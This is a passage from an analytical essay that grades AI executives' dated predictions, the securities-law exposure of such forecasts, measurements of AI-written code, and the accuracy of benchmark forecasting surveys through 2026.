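The later suit, filed in February 2023, was about self-driving cars, for which Musk had repeatedly missed the dates he gave. Investors challenged statements from 2019 to 2023 about the technology's safety, abilities and timing. The trial judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were covered by the safe harbour, too general to sue over or not false when Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Musk had made nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares during the period, but the judge did not accept this as a sign that he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The judge also did not accept that his "hands-on" management showed he knew more than he disclosed.

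The appeals court agreed on December 2, 2025 that the suit should be dismissed (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*). It regarded some of the statements about timing as opinions. On the others, it noted that Tesla had never told California's regulators that the projected timeline was impossible, and had confirmed that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", according to the ruling as quoted in *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*.

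The court decided only that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk's statements were false when he made them, not that his dates were reasonable. Extending a trend is a weak way to predict a date if the remaining problems are harder than those already solved, but someone who does so can sincerely believe the resulting date. An AI executive who predicts AGI by extending a curve of test scores would have much the same defence.

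In January 2026, the judges refused to rehear the case. By April, Tesla was asking a court to dismiss another investor suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

### Penalties for false claims about AI

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can challenge a forecast even when shareholders cannot. The SEC and the Justice Department both had investigations open into Tesla's self-driving claims when the trial judge ruled in 2024. But the SEC's best-known cases over AI concern what companies said their technology was already doing:

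- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 between them for false claims about their use of AI.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant-technology company, had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine.
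- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping-app company called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

None of these cases depended on a missed date. Investigators can check a claim about the present against company records, but punishing a failed forecast normally requires evidence of what the speaker believed or left out. The Nate case also shows that the SEC can bring cases over claims made by private companies.

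### What companies tell investors and what they say elsewhere

Two AI developers went public in 2026, so investors can now compare their executives' public remarks with legal filings. SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI company xAI, listed in June. It warned in its filing that its plans for AI computing in orbit relied on unproven technology and "may not achieve commercial viability". The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) called this far more cautious than Musk's public statements. Even so, the filing included a plan to deploy AI satellites from 2028, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

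Securities law requires companies to list the risks they face, and a statement that something "may not" work is compatible with almost any probability of failure, so the warning does not show that SpaceX privately expected the project to fail. Going public did not make Musk more cautious. Just after the IPO he said in a video that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and in August he predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Neither statement is a projection of SpaceX's revenue, so a shareholder would struggle to blame a loss on either one.

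Anthropic used different tones for different audiences. It confidentially submitted a draft of its registration document, the S-1, on June 1. Three days later, two of its staff published a blog post about AI systems that could design and train their own successors, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. In the public S-1 of October 26, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. He also said that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

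The S-1 also covered how fast AI might improve. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have brought otherwise. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

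| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. |
| November 2 | It had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. |

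Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. By contrast, Amodei has said AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

The forecast behind the November 10 statement has no date, so it cannot miss a deadline. But in the statement Anthropic also made a claim about the present, that it had made this determination on the grounds it gave. If its internal forecasts had shown no such acceleration, people who bought shares in the IPO could argue that the claim was false. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. Forecasts that the company makes from now on can qualify for the safe harbour, but those it made in connection with the IPO cannot.

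OpenAI remained private. It filed for an IPO on June 8, according to PitchBook (2026), but *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of safety concerns. Later that month he gave no listing date, and on the same day he told 2,500 developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have an AI research intern within 12 months, and had succeeded. He had first presented this as a goal that the company might miss. A listed company could describe its past goals just as generously in a speech, but investors could check the speech against its filings.

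### More accurate, or only more hedged?

The earlier condition for when announcing a date pays left out legal penalties. With them, it becomes

G > p(L + kD) / (1 + r)ⁿ

D is the cost of losing a lawsuit, k is the chance of losing one after a miss, and the other terms are as before. If D were $10 billion and k were 1%, the risk of a lawsuit would add $100 million to the expected loss from a miss. That is small compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

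An executive who privately expects to miss the date faces a much larger k, because a colleague might testify or internal forecasts might come out. The law should therefore discourage dates that executives know to be false. It does little to discourage sincere over-optimism, which may be the more common problem because of self-selection. Executives can also lower k by adding warnings or leaving out the date, but neither improves the forecast.

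The 2026 filings fit this reasoning. They are more hedged than the executives' public remarks, and Anthropic's is less specific about timing, but they don't show that the remaining dates are more accurate. If dates in filings did come true more often, that might be because lawyers had removed the doubtful ones. A better test would compare the dates each company gave before and after listing, matched for difficulty and for how far ahead they were. SpaceX and Anthropic have not been listed long enough for that comparison.

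## How accurate have executives' dated claims about AI been?

Most of the best-known dates that executives have given for AI were too early. Some were wrong by months and others by many years, and a few claims were worded too loosely for any outcome to refute them. Three of the ten claims below still have open deadlines in December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
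|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for cars in about two years | December 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human "next year" | December 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Cannot fail |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 | December 2025 | Partly right |
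| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that can do a mid-level engineer's work, "probably in 2025" | December 2025 | Missed, probably by months |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | About March 2027 | Open |
| Musk, June 2025 | Superintelligence in 2025 or, "for sure", in 2026 | December 31, 2026 | Open |
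| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own grading |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI handling most or all of software engineers' work in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Open |

### Musk on cars and on superhuman AI

Musk has predicted self-driving Teslas nearly every year since 2015. He has fairly consistently promised a car that needs nobody to watch the road, so its owner could sleep on the way. He made these eight statements in interviews, on investor calls and at public events.

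| Statement | Occasion | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Interview with Fortune | December 2017 |
| June 2016 | Code Conference | June 2018 |
| April 2017 | TED talk | April 2019 |
| February 2019 | ARK Invest podcast | End of 2020 |
| December 2020 | Interview with Axel Springer | End of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Tesla earnings call | End of 2022 |
| April 2023 | Tesla earnings call | End of 2023 |
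| October 2024 | Tesla's robotaxi event | End of 2025 |

Tesla missed all eight deadlines. In June 2025 it opened a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. In January 2026, eight years after the first deadline, it began offering some rides there without one. This was still a company-run service in one city, not a feature that every owner could use.

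The best defence of Musk, which also helped Tesla in court, is that he was sincerely extending a trend, and the cars did keep improving. This explains his first two or three missed dates better than the later ones, because by 2022 he had good evidence that extending the trend gave dates that were too early.

In March 2024 Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", without saying what "smarter" meant. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, judged this "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. In Musk's favour, by the end of 2025 no person could match the best models' breadth of knowledge, and a Google model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But he was wrong if being smarter includes doing a skilled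 job without supervision.

In June 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure," which sets a deadline of December 31, 2026. This time he defined the term as "smarter than any human at anything". AI already beats specialists in some fields, but "anything" is a very high standard, and people were still correcting AI agents on ordinary research tasks this summer.

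### Altman and Zuckerberg on 2025

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that keeps a running record of well-known predictions, counts this forecast as a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

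That seems too harsh, because Altman said "may" and "first", and by late 2025 agents were writing a large part of the code at Anthropic. His claim about company output was less accurate. OpenAI reports that even its own median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026.

The best evidence on other companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. People still had to check the agents' work, and reviewers took longer, sent back a larger share of the code for revision and wrote more comments.

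Zuckerberg made a stronger and a weaker version of his claim in the same month. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid level engineer", as TheCable reported. On Meta's earnings call, he said only that 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" such an agent, according to the transcript in Fortune (2025). He predicted a working product on the podcast, but his statement to investors could be true even if nobody had built one.

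Data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, help test the stronger version. Junior engineers carry out tasks someone else has specified, while more experienced ones get a goal and work out the approach themselves. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Anthropic's model Claude succeeded without needing correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months from about 26% in late 2025. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, an engineer who succeeded on three-quarters of such tasks might count as mid-level, but one who succeeded on only a quarter would not, so Zuckerberg's date was probably too early by several months.

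The evidence for the weaker version is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. But he was still deciding what to build and directing the agents, and a mid-level engineer does some of that too.

Zuckerberg gave a more checkable forecast in April 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding-agent projects, not counting autocomplete. That deadline passed in October 2026. Meta's goal for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they contribute. The goal makes it plausible that his forecast came true, but it doesn't show how much code AI actually wrote.

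### When did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his coding prediction in March 2025 while answering a question about jobs. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to specify the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

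He did not say whose code he meant, or whether to count every line AI produced or only the lines people kept, and the answer depends heavily on both.

Amodei's claim probably looks most accurate if it is read as applying to Anthropic alone, since the company has easy access to its own product and good reason to use it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim in October 2025, about seven months after Amodei made it. Redwood, an AI safety research group, drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if single-use scripts were also counted.

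Amodei's account varied. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the "absolutely true" remark without this qualification.

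By January 2026, Cherny was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. But a measurement the company published in June put Claude's share of the code merged in May at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company said its leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code.

The measured figure may be too low, because Anthropic's system for attributing code has gaps and some of the lines it does not credit to Claude came from other automatic tools. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, other tools generated 10 and people typed 8, Claude's share would be 82% of all lines but 91% of the lines written by Claude or a person. Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026 on a reasonable definition, but that was 14 months after the prediction, about three times the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's range.

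Redwood suggested that Amodei's range implied about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. A miss at that probability gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but far better than the 1 he would have scored had he claimed certainty.

If the claim covers **all the leading AI companies**, Google has to reach 90% as well. AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, according to McKenna (2024). Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reported a share of 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google counts code that AI generated and engineers approved, which may differ from what Anthropic counts. If Google's share kept rising at four percentage points a month, it would have passed 90% around August. But EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still citing the April figure in late October.

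Nobody has directly measured the share of code that AI writes across all software. The largest survey is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said that agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month, and that they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% with none. These figures add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges. Scaling the total to 100% lowers the agents' share to about 42%. Only 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

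The survey measures what the average developer does, which can differ greatly from the share of all code that agents write. If agents write 10% of one developer's 1,000 lines and 90% of another's 8,000, the average share is 50%, but agents write 81% of the combined code. Heavy users of agents do seem to produce much more code. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

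Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) used this argument to offer a qualified defence of Amodei a year after his prediction. It suggested that AI might by then be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code, because people were using it to create software that nobody would otherwise have written.

Activity on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is stored, gives the idea some support. Anthropic reported that GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved batches of changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people still made a billion commits a year by hand, those would be about 7% of the total at the mid-2026 rate. The estimate is rough because agents may save their work in smaller batches and some of the growth may come from other automated tools.

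Counts of labelled commits look much lower. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) found that Claude Code authored 4% of public GitHub commits in early February. They forecast that it would author more than 20% of daily commits by the end of the year, which has also not yet ended. Their figures cover only one company's tool.

| Whose code | Latest figure | When it reached 90% |
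|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | More than 80%, May 2026 | Perhaps by May 2026, after allowing for undercounting |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimates | Probably between late 2025 and mid-2026 |
| Google, new code | 75%, April 2026 | Not by April 2026 |
| The average professional developer | About 47%, mid-2026 | Not yet |
| All new lines worldwide | No direct measurement | Unknown |

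Amodei missed his original deadline on every well-supported reading of his prediction. On the most favourable readings, he was roughly right about the direction but months too early. If he meant ordinary professional developers, AI was only about halfway to what he predicted nine months after the deadline.

Reaching 90% also changes a programmer's output less than it may seem. If a share f of a job becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

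1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code and that coding becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cited when it reported that human review of code had become a new bottleneck.

Line counts can also rise faster than useful work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggested that AI code might be wordier than human code, that much of it might be low-value work people would previously have skipped, and that some researchers might be writing code because it is fun to do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

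### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to work alone for hours, days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast if 2026 ends without it.

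Anthropic went further in March 2025. In a submission to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission gave four criteria, which jessicata quotes:

- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use of every interface available to a person doing digital work
- autonomous reasoning through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks
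- the ability to interface with the physical world

The same month, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI of this kind was two, three or "maybe four" years away, and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. His range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, while the company's own window ends around March 2027, so anyone grading these claims has to decide whether the forecast was Anthropic's or its chief executive's.

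A reader commenting on jessicata's list pointed out that the criteria are less demanding than they sound, because discoveries that win Nobel Prizes usually take years, while Anthropic required only that AI handle tasks lasting up to a few weeks. Some evidence from 2026 comes close to that standard. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

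However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Whether the company meets its deadline may depend on whether a system that does brilliant work on problems people choose counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineers' work, Fortune reported. That is a much larger claim than his earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of the code, because it includes the design and judgement he had said programmers would keep. The twelve months end in January 2027.

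His co-founder Jack Clark made a prediction in May that will be easier to score because it includes a probability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### The OpenAI research intern

Altman set the research-intern target in October 2025, and OpenAI declared it met on September 6, 2026. It is the clearest case of an AI company naming a demanding ability, setting a date less than a year away, and then publishing data about the result.

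OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported the same few-day threshold in March, so the company did not invent it after seeing the results. By then, though, five of the eleven months between the announcement and the deadline had passed.

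The most quoted evidence is the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated this by adding up the agents' running time and dividing it into eight-hour days. A researcher who runs three agents at once for eight hours uses three agent-workdays, even if the agents produce nothing useful. The figure therefore doesn't measure output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the number might give the false impression that each researcher had gained three more colleagues.

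Until June, the agents' total running time was still less than the hours people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then, so AI agents don't explain the whole increase.

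The success rates are more direct evidence about the claim. From January to July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several difficulty levels, according to an AI classifier that checked the results. But people still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The definition also covers tasks that take a few days, and those probably needed even more help, since OpenAI said that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work.

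OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had met it, as Gear Live (2026) observed. An outside test could give the same two-day tasks to agents and human interns and have a judge assess the results without knowing who produced them. Human interns also need plenty of direction, so on the published evidence OpenAI seems to have met the target, though under a generous definition.

A more modest OpenAI forecast also came true. In 2025 the company said it expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries", and the Anthropic safety experiment alone would satisfy that. Such cautious forecasts get much less attention than promises of superintelligence.

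### Do the dates recede?

A forecaster may keep predicting that something is two years away. To test for this, plot each predicted date P against the date S on which the person made the prediction, and fit a straight line:

P = a + bS

The slope b is how many years later the predicted date gets for each year that passes. If b is 1, the event stays the same number of years away. If b is 0, the predicted date doesn't change. If b is negative, the forecaster keeps moving the date earlier.

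Across Musk's eight self-driving predictions, the deadline moved later by about 0.85 years for each year that passed, a slope of about 0.85. In December 2015 he gave a deadline of the end of 2017, and in October 2024 he gave the end of 2025. The slope is a little below 1 because his early deadlines were about two years away and his later ones about one year away.

The slope for his superhuman AI dates depends heavily on which statements one includes. His predictions of March 2024, June 2025 and August 2026 had deadlines at the ends of 2025, 2026 and 2027, a slope of about 0.8. Adding his July 2020 statement to the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years reduces the slope to about 0.4. The definitions also differ between statements, so neither figure is very reliable.

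The date predicted by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has barely moved, giving a slope of roughly 0. Around 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He gave the same date in 2023 and again in 2025, when he remarked that it now meant a 50% chance in the next three years. That consistency is impressive given how much AI changed over the period, but the forecast's accuracy can't be judged yet because 2028 has not arrived.

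The result for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is less certain. He has said that he and his co-founders saw AGI as a 20-year project when they started the company in 2010, which implies a date of 2030. In 2025 he gave one estimate of three to five years and another of five to ten. The midpoints of these ranges give a slope between about −0.1 and 0.2, so his date has stayed roughly the same. But he described the 20-year plan in hindsight, and his ranges are wide enough that his date could have moved by several years.

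Altman's dates can't be used to measure how his timeline has changed, because he keeps changing the event. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which suggests the early 2030s. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. That October he gave the March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. The dates get earlier, but the last is for a system that does only one kind of job.

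Even a slope of 1 does not prove that a forecaster is careless. Suppose someone thinks a breakthrough has a 20% chance in any given year, regardless of how long people have been waiting. Their median forecast is then always about three years away, so each year without a breakthrough makes the predicted date a year later.

This defence fails for Musk's self-driving dates. For his median date to stay one year away, he would have had to give success a 50% chance each year. At those odds, the chance of seven failures in a row, from 2019 through 2025, would have been 1 in 128. He also often expressed much more than 50% confidence.

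The test is harder on people who give short deadlines. Someone who predicts an event for next year soon has to revise the date if it doesn't happen, while a prediction of 2028 can stay unchanged for years because nothing has yet contradicted it. People stop predicting an event once it happens, so most of the long series available to plot come from people who were wrong. The difference between Musk's slope and Legg's therefore partly reflects how far ahead each was looking.

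### How much does one hit in five prove?

By September 4, 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted one as a hit. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about agents and Amodei's about code. Five results are too few to show much about how reliable such claims are in general.

To see how little, start by treating every possible hit rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After h hits in n independent claims, the estimated hit rate is

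(h + 1) / (n + 2)

For one hit in five, that gives 2/7, or about 29%. The true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 4% and 64%, so five claims are too few to tell whether the forecasters are almost always wrong or right more often than not.

Changing one verdict would change the score a lot. If the Ledger had accepted Altman's claim about agents, it would have counted two hits in five, giving an estimate of 43% and a range of about 12% to 78%. The score therefore depends partly on how generously the grader reads his phrase "may see the first".

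Even the hit is questionable as a forecast. The Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a bet with fellow AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but his estimate was too low to count as a prediction that it would happen.

Neither he nor Hinton was speaking as an AI company executive. That leaves three executives' claims, and the Ledger graded all three as misses. Zero hits in three gives an estimated hit rate of 20%, with a range of about 1% to 60%. All three claims depended on how quickly AI improved in 2025, so the true uncertainty is greater than that range.

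These ranges don't account for how the claims were selected. The Ledger says it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. jessicata's larger collection has a similar problem. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded overestimated AI's progress, but she noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive. Neither list can show how often executives are right when they make unremarkable predictions.

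## How accurate have forecasts of test scores and technical milestones been?

Everyone in a survey about benchmark scores answers the same questions, so nobody can pick out the most striking forecasts afterwards, as they can with executives' predictions. Several hundred people with high expectations of AI forecast most 2025 scores well. Forecasters looking further ahead, or at mathematical research, mostly expected much slower progress than AI made.

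### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asked people to forecast five benchmark scores and several wider effects of AI for the end of the year. It recruited the 421 participants mainly through the social network X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

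Half the participants thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, though usually for five years or less.

About a third of the respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised the best scores on two of the benchmarks. The last column gives the rise implied by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, with both measured from the score after o3.

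| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (0 = the starting code, 1 = a human expert's result) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
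| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but luck played a part in both. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better. On FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the 24% starting score, while Epoch measured the final score. Epoch had measured o3 at about 19%, so on a consistent measure the score rose by 22 points, compared with the 16 that forecasters expected.

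The forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench. Based on the few dozen participants who explained their answers, Epoch thought that many had reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would bring more scrutiny.

Participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies tune their models for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score had stopped near 81%. Flawed questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test, and the many models Epoch had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

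Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, with a low of 70% on Cybench. The ranges were therefore very well calibrated overall, although the five scores tend to rise together, so they count as fewer than five independent tests.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores will soon lead to machines that can do every job. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third.

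### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The same people were much less accurate about the effects of AI. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, although the December total was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8 times. Participants were also overconfident, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Epoch AI pointed out that these forecasters were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else,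 and even they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

By contrast, they overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached about 0.6%.

Other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models.

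| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Raised it |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Raised it |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Raised it |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Removed the category |

On the three settled questions, the median answers have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons question. Many participants thought AI would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and participants underestimated how soon that would happen.

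AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. One question is what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number, will be as of December 31, 2026. In Manifold's betting market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the probability was 54% for a score between 170 and 180 and 28% for a lower score.

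A more conventional group of experts made a forecast for 2026 that has already proved much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in its survey expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

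### Earlier forecasts were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best AI then scored 6.9%. The combined forecast for June 30, 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model, released right at the deadline, scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected a similar score, about 52%, by June 2025, three years later.

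They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, forecasting 57% when the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberately misleading pictures. Minerva's score on MATH would have been hard to predict by extrapolating from earlier scores, since the benchmark was only a few months old when the contest began and there was hardly any trend. Google had also trained the model on a large amount of scientific text, had it write out its reasoning several times, and taken the most common answer.

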